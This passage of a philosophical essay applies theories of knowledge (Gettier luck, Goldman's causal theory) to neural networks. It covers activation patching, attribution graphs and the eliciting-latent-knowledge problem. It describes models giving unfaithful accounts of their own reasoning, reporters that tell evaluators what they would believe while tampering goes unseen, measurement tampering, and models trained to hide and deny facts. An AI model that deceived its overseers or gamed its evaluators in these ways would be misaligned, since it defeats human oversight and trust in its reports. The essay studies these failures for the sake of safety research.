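When a language model recalls a memorized answer, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, training gave it the answer itself and not just an ability to work it out. Training is then part of how the belief was formed, so it matters whether a different random seed would have led the model to answer "Sydney". This proposal narrows the generality problem but does not solve it, because some cases fall in between, such as a model that combines a remembered fact with a calculation.

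### What the developer knows

Even if the network's answer about the cow on the beach isn't lucky, the developer's belief in it may be. Her only evidence is the 95% score, which she would have seen with any of the ten seeds. With nine of them, she would have trusted a network that was wrong about this cow. She is like the traveller who happened to pick the one genuine timetable app from a store full of imitations.

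She may also believe, correctly, that her network recognizes cows by their shape. If she has never heard of shortcuts, the test score may justify that belief. If it does, this is a Gettier case involving environmental luck, because her network has the ability but her way of choosing networks would usually have given her one without it. A developer who has read about the hundred BERTs has a weaker claim to justification, because she knows that an ordinary test score doesn't distinguish networks with the ability from those without it. If she doesn't check further and still believes hers has it, she is closer to Dylan guessing the top card.

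The first developer has a weaker claim to knowledge than Henry does, although philosophers who think he knows he is looking at a barn might say that she knows too. Henry can tell barns by sight from most other things he will ever see, and fake barns are rare. Her test never distinguishes shape networks from background networks, and this recipe produces mostly background networks.

She can test the network on cows without grass and camels without sand. If it passes, she has evidence that she wouldn't have had with a network that relied on the background. She was still lucky that training produced a network that could pass, but that luck no longer prevents her from having knowledge, just as someone who happens to overhear a conversation can still know what was said.

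She could also train a hundred networks, run this test on all of them and keep the best. Jordan's results show that this would work if the scores differ by far more than noise could explain. When they range from 0% to 66%, as they did on the swapped sentences, the best network will probably do well on new examples of the same kind. When they range from 94% to 95%, the best network may have scored highest only because of the particular pictures in the test. She could check by testing it on a second set of pictures that she didn't use to choose it.

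## Testing what causes an answer inside the model

A developer who tests her network on images of cows without grass learns which answers it gives, but she has to guess what caused them. She could instead look for the cause inside the network. This approach fits the causal anti-luck condition.

### What the causal theory requires

In *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, Goldman (1967) proposed that a person knows something exactly when an "appropriate" causal connection links the fact itself to the person's belief in it. In one of his examples, a man sees solidified lava and concludes that a nearby mountain erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption, he knows that the mountain erupted. But suppose someone removed all the lava, and a century later someone else, who had never heard of the eruption, put lava there to make it look as if the mountain had erupted. The man has the same evidence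 and true belief, but he doesn't know that the mountain erupted, because the eruption didn't cause his belief.

For Goldman, a belief can also be knowledge if it shares a cause with the fact that makes it true. Suppose a woman tells a friend on Sunday that she will go downtown on Monday, and she does. Her trip can't have caused the friend's belief on Sunday, but her intention caused both the trip and the belief. If she had changed her mind and kidnappers had then forced her to go downtown, the friend's belief would have been true but would not have been knowledge.

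However, a causal chain from a fact to a belief isn't always enough for knowledge. In another example, a reporter observes that something is true, but a misprint makes his newspaper say the opposite. A reader overlooks the word "not" and so believes the truth. The fact led to her belief, but only because two errors cancelled out, as they seemed to in the model's calculation of 15% of 80. Goldman therefore requires anyone who relies on inference to reconstruct the important links in the chain correctly. He counts perception, memory and correctly reconstructed inference as appropriate causes, and allows that there may be others.

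The causal theory, which requires that the fact itself cause the belief, has an advantage over most repairs to justified true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Linda Zagzebski's recipe for defeating any added condition that a false belief could also meet. One takes a justified false belief that meets the condition, then changes the story so that the belief is true by luck. The recipe doesn't work against the causal theory, because a belief caused by the fact itself can't be false.

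Fake barns are still a problem for the causal theory. A real barn causes Henry's belief through ordinary eyesight, so the theory implies that he knows he is looking at a barn. In 1976, Goldman conceded the problem and stopped requiring that a belief be causally connected to the fact. He instead required that the believer be able to distinguish the truth from relevant alternatives. Suppose Sam sees Judy in the street, where her identical twin Trudy might well have been instead. Sam knows that he is looking at Judy only if he would not have mistaken Trudy for her.

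Mathematics raises a different problem, because the fact that 36 + 59 = 95 isn't an event and doesn't seem to cause anything. Goldman set such truths aside in 1967 because he thought justified true belief was an adequate account of our knowledge of them. The case of the students who got (−8) − (−5) right with a faulty rule suggests that he was wrong, at least if they had good reason to trust the rule.

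### Believing something because it is true

Some philosophers think knowledge requires the truth of a belief to explain it, instead of cause it. Bogardus and Perrin (2020), in *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, argue that a person knows p only if the truth of p plays a crucial role in explaining why they believe it. To decide what is crucial, they adapt a test from the philosopher Michael Strevens. The test starts with everything that helps explain the belief and removes details for as long as the explanation still works. The details that can't be removed are the crucial ones.

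Bogardus and Perrin use a clock to argue that knowledge doesn't require safety. At 8:22, Smith reads the time from an extremely accurate atomic clock. A radioactive isotope nearby could decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. If it had decayed and Smith had looked a little earlier or later, she would have been wrong, so her belief is unsafe. But the isotope hasn't decayed, and the clock shows 8:22 because it is 8:22. They find it obvious that she knows the time.

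In *The Explanationist and the Modalist*, Mortini replies with the example of a clock that a manufacturing defect stops at exactly 8:22, just as Russell looks at it. This clock also shows 8:22 because it is 8:22, yet Mortini thinks nobody can learn the time from a stopped clock. Bogardus and Perrin (2023), in *A Defense of Explanationism against Recent Objections*, answer that the clock is only just stopping, so Russell reads it at the last moment when he could learn the time from it.

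Bogardus and Perrin don't take a side on fake barns. If there are few fakes, Henry has the experience of seeing a barn because there is one in front of him, but if there are many, a better explanation may be that he is in a district full of things that look like barns. Similarly, when a truck has spilled nails and screws all over a road, it hardly matters which one punctured a tyre. Bogardus and Perrin suggest philosophers disagree about Henry because they disagree about which explanation is better.

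Bogardus and Perrin discuss another example, from Gualtiero Piccinini. One person says that the rat is on the vat, a second mishears this as "the cat is on the mat" and repeats it, and a third mishears that as "the rat is on the vat." If the two listeners mishear words at random, the third person is right by luck. But if their mistakes always reverse each other, Bogardus and Perrin say that the third person knows where the rat is, just as a print made from a photographic negative can show a scene faithfully. Similarly, one layer of a network might store a feature in reverse and a later layer turn it back, so an answer isn't necessarily lucky just because an internal state looks wrong to a researcher.

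On one view, people are in direct contact with simple mathematical facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4, through rational intuition. Such contact would be hard to look for in a network. It is easier to test whether the network's answer depends on the numbers in the way that addition requires. A system that gives 95 for 36 + 59 because it can add should give 94 for 36 + 58.

### From the fact to the answer

When a model answers p because p is true, an *outer link* connects the fact to a state inside the model that represents it, and an *inner link* connects that state to the answer. For a barn classifier, the outer link runs from the barn through the camera to the internal state. For an answer from memory, the outer link runs through the people who recorded the fact and the training that adjusted the weights.

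In Alice's case, only the outer link is broken. She reads the clock correctly and believes it, but what it shows no longer depends on the time. The inner link can also fail while the outer one holds. For example, inside the small network that Du and colleagues trained on sums, a memorized wrong digit replaced the correct one.

Finding a fact represented inside a model doesn't show that the model used it. To test that, a researcher has to change the representation and see whether the answer changes. Goldman said his theory stated what knowledge is, not how to find out whether someone has it, and he admitted that finding out might be impossible in some cases. But the link between a representation and an answer is much easier to examine in a network than in a person, because researchers can read and change the network's activity.

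### Swapping Texas for California

The capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin. A model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have learned a direct association between the two cities. *Activation patching* helps to distinguish these routes. An activation is a number that the network computes while processing an input, and a language model computes a long list of them for each word at each layer. The method works as follows:

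1. Run the model on the Dallas question and record the probabilities of "Austin" and "Sacramento".
2. Run it on the same question about Oakland, which is in California, and store the activations.
3. Run the Dallas question again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and one word with those from the Oakland run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Check how far the answer has moved from Austin towards Sacramento.
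5. Repeat this at other layers and words to find where the swap matters.

To measure the movement, let $d$ be the logarithm of the probability of "Sacramento" minus that of "Austin". The effect of the swap is

$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{Dallas}}}{d_{\text{Oakland}}-d_{\text{Dallas}}}.$$

If $d$ is −6 for Dallas, 6 for Oakland and 3 after the swap, the effect is 9/12, or 75%.

A large effect doesn't by itself show that the model used the state. Overwriting the word "Dallas" in the first layer turns the question into one about Oakland, so a model that linked cities directly with capitals would also answer "Sacramento". The researcher needs activations that represent California and not Oakland, which she could take from a question that mentions California but none of its cities. She could also patch them into other questions, where they should change the model's answer about the state's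 governor but not its answer about the city's mayor.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed such swaps into a formal test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). One first writes down an algorithm $H$ that the network $N$ might be following. Here it has one intermediate variable, $Z$, which is the state containing the city, and its output is the capital of $Z$. One then chooses a part $V$ of the network that might play the role of $Z$. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on a base question $b$ while giving $V$ the value that it has for a source question $s$. The network implements the algorithm, with $V$ in the role of $Z$, if

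$$N\big(b;\,V\leftarrow V(s)\big)=H\big(b;\,Z\leftarrow Z(s)\big)\quad\text{for every } b \text{ and } s.$$

With Dallas as the base and Oakland as the source, the algorithm and the network should both output "Sacramento". When the base and source are the same, the swap changes nothing, so the condition also requires the network to give the algorithm's normal answers. If the algorithm has several intermediate variables, the condition must hold when any combination of them is swapped. This relation is called *causal abstraction*, because the algorithm leaves out most of the network's detail but describes its causes and effects correctly.

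Real networks seldom pass for every pair of questions, so researchers report the percentage of pairs that match. A swap that did nothing would still match when the base and source cities are in the same state, which would happen in 2% of pairs if the cities were spread evenly over 50 states.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method to trace individual answers by the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate the model's internal computations using *features*, units that each tend to respond to one recognizable theme. They then drew *attribution graphs*, which show how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the answer.

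The graph for the Dallas question contained a route from Dallas through features for Texas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity of the Texas features with that of California features, the model answered "Sacramento". Swapping in features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". These results are good evidence that the model had a general step from a territory to its capital.

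The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both routes. Goldman discusses a similar case from Keith Lehrer. Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he thinks his colleagues Jones and Brown each own one, but only Jones does. Goldman says that Smith still knows someone in his office owns a Ford, because one proper connection with the fact is enough. By the same reasoning, a crude association between Dallas and Austin wouldn't make the model's answer lucky if the route through Texas was sufficient.

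The researchers also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One route estimated the size of the sum, using features such as one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. Another used a kind of lookup table to find that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together the routes gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1.

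The method is odd but doesn't depend on luck. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95. The model's false account of its method came after the answer, unlike the false steps that models can write beforehand, so it couldn't have affected the sum. Someone who believed the account would misunderstand how the model got the sum, though the sum is correct.

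Barez and colleagues describe another case, in which researchers gave the model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation in which a cosine of 0.8 led to 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and chosen 0.8 because it would give 4. If the hint had happened to be right, the answer would have been correct because of the hint and not because of the calculation. A reader who trusted the derivation would then, like Smith, have a justified belief that was true by luck.

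These cases don't show how often models work this way. Lindsey and colleagues said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples come from the prompts that were easier to analyze.

### Two-step questions without a direct route

Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model can easily learn a direct association between them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Sohee Yang and colleagues looked for questions that models were unlikely to have learned to answer this way. One example is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training data, and questions that models could guess.

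They then counted how often a model that knew both facts combined them without writing out any steps. The best models did so about 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. The researchers could also read the intermediate answer from a model's internal states more often for the kinds of question that models answered well. This fits a two-step route but, unlike a successful swap, doesn't prove that the intermediate state caused the answer.

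In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so no earlier text could have linked the starting point with the answer. Without written steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one, so the failure wasn't a general inability to take two steps.

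Newer models do better on real facts. Ryan Greenblatt reported in January 2026 that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 60% of his two-step questions without written reasoning, compared with about 10% for GPT-4. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. The answer is radon, and few texts are likely to connect it with Tesla in this way.

### What a successful swap leaves open

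Patching combines parts of two runs, which can put the network into a state that never arises normally. Suppose a network has two units, $u$ and $v$. Unit $u$ is −1 for Texas and 1 for California, but no later layer uses it. Unit $v$ is always 0, but setting it to 1 would make the network answer "Sacramento". In normal use, neither unit affects the answer.

Now a researcher looks for a direction in the activations that represents the state, and chooses the one in which $u$ and $v$ increase equally. A Texan question gives $(u,v)=(-1,0)$ and a Californian one gives $(1,0)$. Swapping only the part of the activations that lies along her direction adds 1 to both units, which gives

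$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1).$$

A researcher who overwrites part of a network's activity may get it to name Sacramento as a state's capital only because she has switched on a unit that is normally never active. She would then be wrong to conclude that she has found the network's representation of the state. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described illusions of this kind in 2023. A researcher could also wrongly conclude that the part she overwrote didn't hold the information, because the network may have a second copy that takes over.

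Even when swaps keep the network in normal states, their results may fit several algorithms. A network that uses the city to find the state, and then the state to find the capital, also implements a simpler algorithm that goes directly from the city to the capital. Both descriptions are correct at their own level of detail, so a researcher who wants to know whether the network represents Texas has to test an algorithm that includes the state.

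A deeper problem is how to choose $V$. A network may spread a concept over thousands of activations, so researchers often train an *alignment map*, a function that translates activations into the variables of the algorithm. They usually use linear maps, which compute weighted sums of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without this restriction, one can map any neural network to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable.

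This is roughly because, if every question produces slightly different activations, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the question from its activations, assign it the right state, and translate a change of state into whatever activations lead to the right capital. The map then contains the geography, even if the network contains none. Sutter and colleagues even found maps that gave perfect accuracy on a language task for networks whose weights were still random.

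They conclude that causal abstraction is informative only when combined with an assumption about how networks encode information. One such assumption is that the encoding is linear. This may be false, but without it there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity. The problem also affects judgments about whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, because Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that gives a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation.

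Some swaps are still useful despite the proof. Overwriting all the activations at one word requires no trained map, although it gives less precise information. A researcher who trains a map can also train a second one for a network with random weights. If the second map is just as accurate, the first map's accuracy isn't evidence of what the trained network has learned.

### Evidence for the outer link

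All these tests concern the inner link, from a state inside the model to its answer. Researchers might find a state in a Covid detector that is active for Covid patients and causes the diagnosis. Even if that state responds to the space above the patient's shoulders, swapping it between patients will still change the diagnosis as expected. To find out what the state responds to, researchers have to change the input so that the shoulders and the lungs give different signals, much as UNMASK edited sentences to remove a cue while keeping the correct label.

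For a remembered fact, the evidence lies partly in where the training texts came from. If a hoaxer falsely reports that a mayor has resigned, hundreds of websites may copy the story, and the mayor may then resign the same day for unrelated reasons. A model trained on the copies says that she resigned, and a swap shows that its internal representation of the resignation causes this answer. But the representation comes from the hoax, just as the man's belief about the volcano came from the planted lava. A model trained on honest reports with the same wording could have the same weights, so only the history of the texts distinguishes the two models.

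Forgetting where a belief came from doesn't break its causal link to the fact, because Goldman counts memory as an appropriate cause. Like Anna, who forgot that she had read about Canberra in an atlas, a model trained on accurate reference works could meet his condition without being able to name those works.

An answer reached in two steps needs an outer link for each premise, here that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is Texas's capital. Goldman's theory allows causal chains to include inferences, so connecting both premises to the facts is enough. Bogardus and Perrin find deduction much harder to explain. In their example, a mouse is three feet from a four-foot pole with an owl on top, and someone deduces from these distances that the mouse is five feet from the owl. She seems to believe this because of the other two distances, not because the mouse is five feet from the owl.

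Evidence about the surroundings matters too, at least for those who think Henry doesn't know he is seeing a barn. Both causal links hold, because a real barn causes the internal state that makes him say "barn", so only a survey of the district would reveal the fakes.

### An irrelevant variable that never changes the answer

A cause inside a model can also be harmless. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to say whether $x$ is 0 or 1. It also receives a second variable, $y$, which is 0 or 1 and has nothing to do with $x$. The model calculates

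$$z=x+0.3xy$$

and answers 1 if $z$ is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| $x$ | $y$ | $z$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.3 | 1 |

The model is always right, so its answers are safe. But when both variables are 1, $y$ raises $z$ from 1 to 1.3, so a method for identifying the inputs behind a decision could reasonably report both variables. Vandenburgh concludes that such a report is only defeasible evidence that something is wrong.

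A causal condition shouldn't count this answer as lucky either. When $x$ and $y$ are both 1, Strevens's test lets us leave out the value of $y$, because $z$ is at least 1 whether $y$ is 0 or 1. We can't leave out the value of $x$, because $z$ might then be 0, so only the truth about $x$ makes a difference. Goldman would probably agree, since he allows someone to know a conclusion that rests on 17 background assumptions when one is false but the other 16 support it well enough. A condition that ruled out every irrelevant influence would exclude almost all knowledge, because irrelevant factors such as the brightness of the day also affect what happens in Henry's eyes.

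The verdict depends on which values $y$ can take. If $y$ could be any number, the model would wrongly answer 0 for $x=1$ whenever

$$1+0.3y\le 0.5,\qquad\text{that is, whenever } y\le -\tfrac{5}{3}.$$

If such values were common where people used the model, a correct answer for $x=1$ and $y=0$ would be unsafe, even though $x$ would still explain it. One can check all four possible inputs to this model, but not every possible X-ray.

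The same reasoning applies to a Covid detector that uses both the lungs and the space above the shoulders. Suppose it gives the lungs a score, adds 0.3 if the space is large, and reports Covid if the total exceeds 0.5. Two patients have Covid, and both X-rays show a large space. The first patient's lungs score 0.9, so the detector would have reported Covid without the extra 0.3. The second patient's lungs score 0.4, so the diagnosis is correct only because of how he was positioned. Replacing the shoulder region in each image with one that shows a small space would change only the second diagnosis.

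On a causal condition, only the second diagnosis is lucky. Someone who requires safety, meaning that the detector couldn't easily have been wrong, might reject both. If healthy patients with a lung score of 0.3 and a large space above their shoulders often come to the hospital, the detector could easily have wrongly reported Covid for one of them.

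## The reporter that says what a human would believe

A system that answers people's questions can be right because of what its examiner believes, much as a Covid detector can be right because of how a patient was positioned. If people reward every answer they think is correct, the system can get the reward by predicting what they will think, and its answers will be right whenever their beliefs are. Researchers call the problem of getting such a system to report what it represents as true *eliciting latent knowledge*, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks.

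### A predictor and a reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, sets out the problem with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for a person to operate, so a computer operates it. A network called the *predictor* receives camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. A search program tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people.

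Some sequences look good only on camera. They might let a thief replace the diamond with a copy, or feed the camera a recording of the undisturbed room. To predict the video in such a case, the predictor has to take into account tampering that the people watching don't know about, so Christiano and colleagues find it natural to say that the predictor "knows" about it.

The proposed solution is a *reporter*, a second output that uses the predictor's internal activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers can train it only on scenes that people understand well enough to label. They hope it will also answer correctly about scenes that would fool people.

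Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. A *direct translator* translates what the predictor represents as true into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is on the pedestal. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. The table gives their answers to the pedestal question.

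| Scene | In training? | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Thief takes the diamond in full view | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thief clumsily covers the camera and takes the diamond | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thief loops the camera feed perfectly and takes the diamond | No | No | No | Yes |
| Thief loops the camera feed perfectly but fails to take the diamond | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

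The reporters get the same score in training and give different answers only when a thief successfully fools people. This is a case of underspecification. But if people mislabel even one scene, the simulator scores higher because it copies their mistake.

### When the simulator is right by luck

In an ordinary scene, the simulator's "yes" isn't lucky. The camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there, and a person who saw the picture would believe it was there for that reason. If the pedestal were empty, the picture would be different and the simulator would output "no", whereas the cow classifier would have output "cow" even for an empty field. The simulator is more like a friend who passes on what a dependable witness believes, and people learn a great deal from such indirect testimony.

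Suppose that a thief loops the camera feed but can't break the lock on the glass case. The diamond is still there, and the simulator answers "yes". This answer, like Alice's belief about the time, is true through intervening luck. The loop broke the link between the diamond and the video, but the answer is still true because the lock happened to hold. If the lock had given way, the simulator would have received the same video and given the same answer.

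The simulator can also end up in Henry's position. Suppose most plans that look good on video do so because they loop the feed, but the vault happens to choose one of the few that leave the camera alone. The simulator's answer now depends on the diamond, but the same method would have failed for most of the plans the vault could easily have chosen instead. A search program that selects plans by how the video looks could well create this situation.

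A direct translator doesn't remove every kind of luck. If the predictor is right about the diamond by luck, so is the translator. The predictor may also not represent whether the theft succeeded, which would leave the translator with nothing to translate. Engineers trained the predictor only to predict video, and once the thief has looped the feed, the diamond no longer affects the video. But the predictor must represent the loop in some form to predict what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues think that an honest answer to whether the video shows what is really happening would be enough for people to reject the plan.

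### Whose knowledge is at issue?

Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge without defining it. One sign is that some feature of the predictor's computation reliably correlates with a fact, and that this correlation makes the predictions good. By this standard, the predictor can know about the loop even though the simulator doesn't use that knowledge.

A person may learn nothing by asking a simulator. Suppose a guard watches the video, believes the diamond is safe, and then asks the reporter. A perfect simulator will agree with her even when she is wrong, so its agreement shouldn't make her more confident. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, point out that a method for eliciting knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than people, as long as its errors don't coincide with theirs.

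The guard could learn from a translator that the camera image is misleading, but it is less clear whether she would then *know* this. If training could just as easily have produced a simulator, she is like the developer whose network happened to recognize cows by their shape. The reporter has the ability she hoped for, but its training score gave her no evidence of that.

### Two remedies and their counterexamples

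Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game. One player proposes a method for training the reporter, and the other describes a situation in which that method would produce a simulator. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely, so a counterexample proves that a method might fail, not that it usually would.

One remedy relies on the order of the predictor's computations. A theft affects the later video, so the predictor may represent the theft first. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed the diamond's location, while the simulator also needs the predictor to compute the video. Engineers could therefore penalize a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it needs.

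In the counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera before it is certain that he will steal anything, and he is so skilful that nobody will notice. When he has finished, he may or may not steal the diamond, but it is already clear that people will believe it is safe. A reporter that stops as soon as it can determine either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so can answer "yes" at this point, sooner than the translator can. If the thief then gives up, the answer is true by luck, as with the looped feed.

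Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for other ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* describe one from Sam Marks that requires the reporter's answers to change smoothly. A thief might steal the diamond behind a screen showing a film of the undisturbed room. He raises the screen in one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The simulator's answer then jumps from "no" to "yes", although this attempt was almost the same as the one before. The translator answers "no" every time. Engineers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little.

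This fails if small changes in the predictor's state can represent large changes in the world. For example, if the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding "not" barely changes the text but reverses its meaning. The penalty would then apply to the translator. Requiring the predictor to use a smoother representation may not help, because the world can change abruptly. A slight change in a ball's momentum can cause a sudden change in its position a few seconds later.

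In some situations, both remedies would still make it harder for a simulator to get through training. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a guaranteed solution exists at about 50%.

### An impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. These are networks of arrows from causes to effects that also include an agent's decisions and reward. In the paper's main example, an agent reads a weather report and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements in the report, but the developers have no measurement of sunshine itself. Sunshine is therefore latent for them, and they can't make the reward depend on it directly.

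Let $Y$ be the variable that a question is about, such as sunshine, and $o$ what the agent observes. The answer $y$ is *honest* if no other value is more probable according to the agent's own model of the world, $A$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y=y\mid o)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_A(Y=\hat y\mid o)\quad\text{for every possible value }\hat y.$$

An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and they mislead him. It can also be true by luck. Friedl and colleagues imagine another referee, who ignores his linesmen's accurate reports because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes. If he rules a player offside on a hunch and happens to be right, his decision is still honest.

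In the weather example, a jammed wind gauge that always shows "no wind" is like a stopped clock. An agent that repeated the reading on a calm day would be right by luck. If the reward depends on the real weather, a capable agent that has learned the gauge is jammed will estimate the wind from other measurements or from how windy it usually is.

The theorem adds an evaluator, whose best guess about $Y$ is $E$. The agent receives a reward when its answer, $D$, equals $E$. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

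- The evaluator is right in every situation available for training but wrong in some other situation.
- The training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that do as well as possible in training, which means that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them.

Under these assumptions, training may produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answer instead of an honest one. The proof compares two goals:

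$$U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D \text{ is the most probable value of } Y \text{ given } o\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \tilde U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D=E\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In training, the evaluator's guess is always the most probable value, so the same answers achieve both goals. An agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in every situation therefore does perfectly in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this agent gives the evaluator's answer even though another answer is more probable under its own model.

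Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes *during* training and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that does as well as possible is dishonest. Suppose 1% of the training scenes contain a glass copy that people always take for the diamond. A reporter that is right about every scene will score 99%, while one that copies people's mistakes will score 100%.

### What a solution could change

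The proof is short because most of the result follows from the assumption of indifference. The paper's abstract describes the theorem as covering every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, which isn't quite the same condition. Even if developers look only at a network's answers, the training program adjusts its weights and may favour one of two networks that answer alike, as with simplicity bias. Such a preference might or might not favour honesty. Christiano and colleagues argue that if the predictor's model of the world is complicated enough, simulating a person could be simpler than translating.

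Developers could also use interpretability methods, as Friedl and colleagues suggest, to reward the agent when its answers match its internal representation of the facts. The right internal states are hard to identify, though, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm.

Christiano and colleagues also consider improving the evaluator by having one person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. She can label the scene correctly because she knows what she did. This would expose a reporter that simulates the people watching, but not one that makes the best possible use of human knowledge. The second kind would detect every trick a human operator could devise but miss one that relied on physics no human understands.

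The theorem also leaves open how often training would go wrong. A strategy might produce honest agents nearly every time, though the training score couldn't confirm this. Dropping other assumptions wouldn't help. For example, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and the problem would be harder if the two divided it differently.

### Models with known errors

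To test methods of eliciting knowledge, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers although it has the information to give right ones. Mallen and colleagues made 96 such "quirky" models by training eight language models separately on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. In arithmetic, the rule for Bob counts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high, so the model accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68. When the question is whether one sentence implies another, the rule depends on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "nobody".

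The researchers then trained *probes* only on easy questions with Alice's name and tested them on hard questions with Bob's. Probes are simple classifiers that read an answer from a model's activations. This setup recreates the problem of the two reporters. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe could learn to detect either.

In the middle layers, the probes mostly continued to detect the correct answer. The researchers measured this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. They then calculated how much of the gap between a poor probe and a good one each method recovered:

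$$\frac{\text{AUROC}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}}-\text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

Probes trained on Bob's answers set the floor, and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts set the ceiling. On hard questions, their average AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of that gap, for an AUROC of about 0.79. It recovered 89% when the test questions weren't harder than the training questions.

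Methods that used almost no labeled answers did worse. One, which searched for a pattern that gave opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation, recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted to Alice's and Bob's questions together. Even the best result comes from favourable conditions. The models still had to answer correctly for Alice, so training pushed them to keep the correct answers available.

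### Measurement tampering and hidden facts

The looped camera is an example of *measurement tampering*, in which a system makes a measurement look good without producing the result being measured. Fabien Roger and colleagues built tests for this in 2023. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes them as generated stories with questions, correct answers and fallible measurements of those answers. Researchers train a classifier on examples where they know the measurement is right, then test whether it can detect false measurements elsewhere. A classifier could do well at this and still miss a looped feed when the diamond is in place, because the measurement is then true.

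Other researchers have trained models to conceal a fact. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to describe a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word with methods that examined the model's internal activity and with methods that did not. In a later paper, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński's team trained three families of models to use a fact but deny knowing it. For example, one model replied as if the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. In the most effective methods, the researchers wrote the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it, without examining its internal activity.

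*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows. *MechELK* (2026), which combines several interpretability methods, claims to identify latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where a model's answer was wrong or evasive. That figure depends on how one decides whether the model knew the answer, which is the hard part of the problem.

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they can check whether they have recovered it. Nobody could check the vault's reporter this way if the tampering was beyond human understanding. A model that conceals a fact may also be able to state it already, whereas a human simulator may never have learned to translate the predictor's state into words.

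### Detecting an unusual cause

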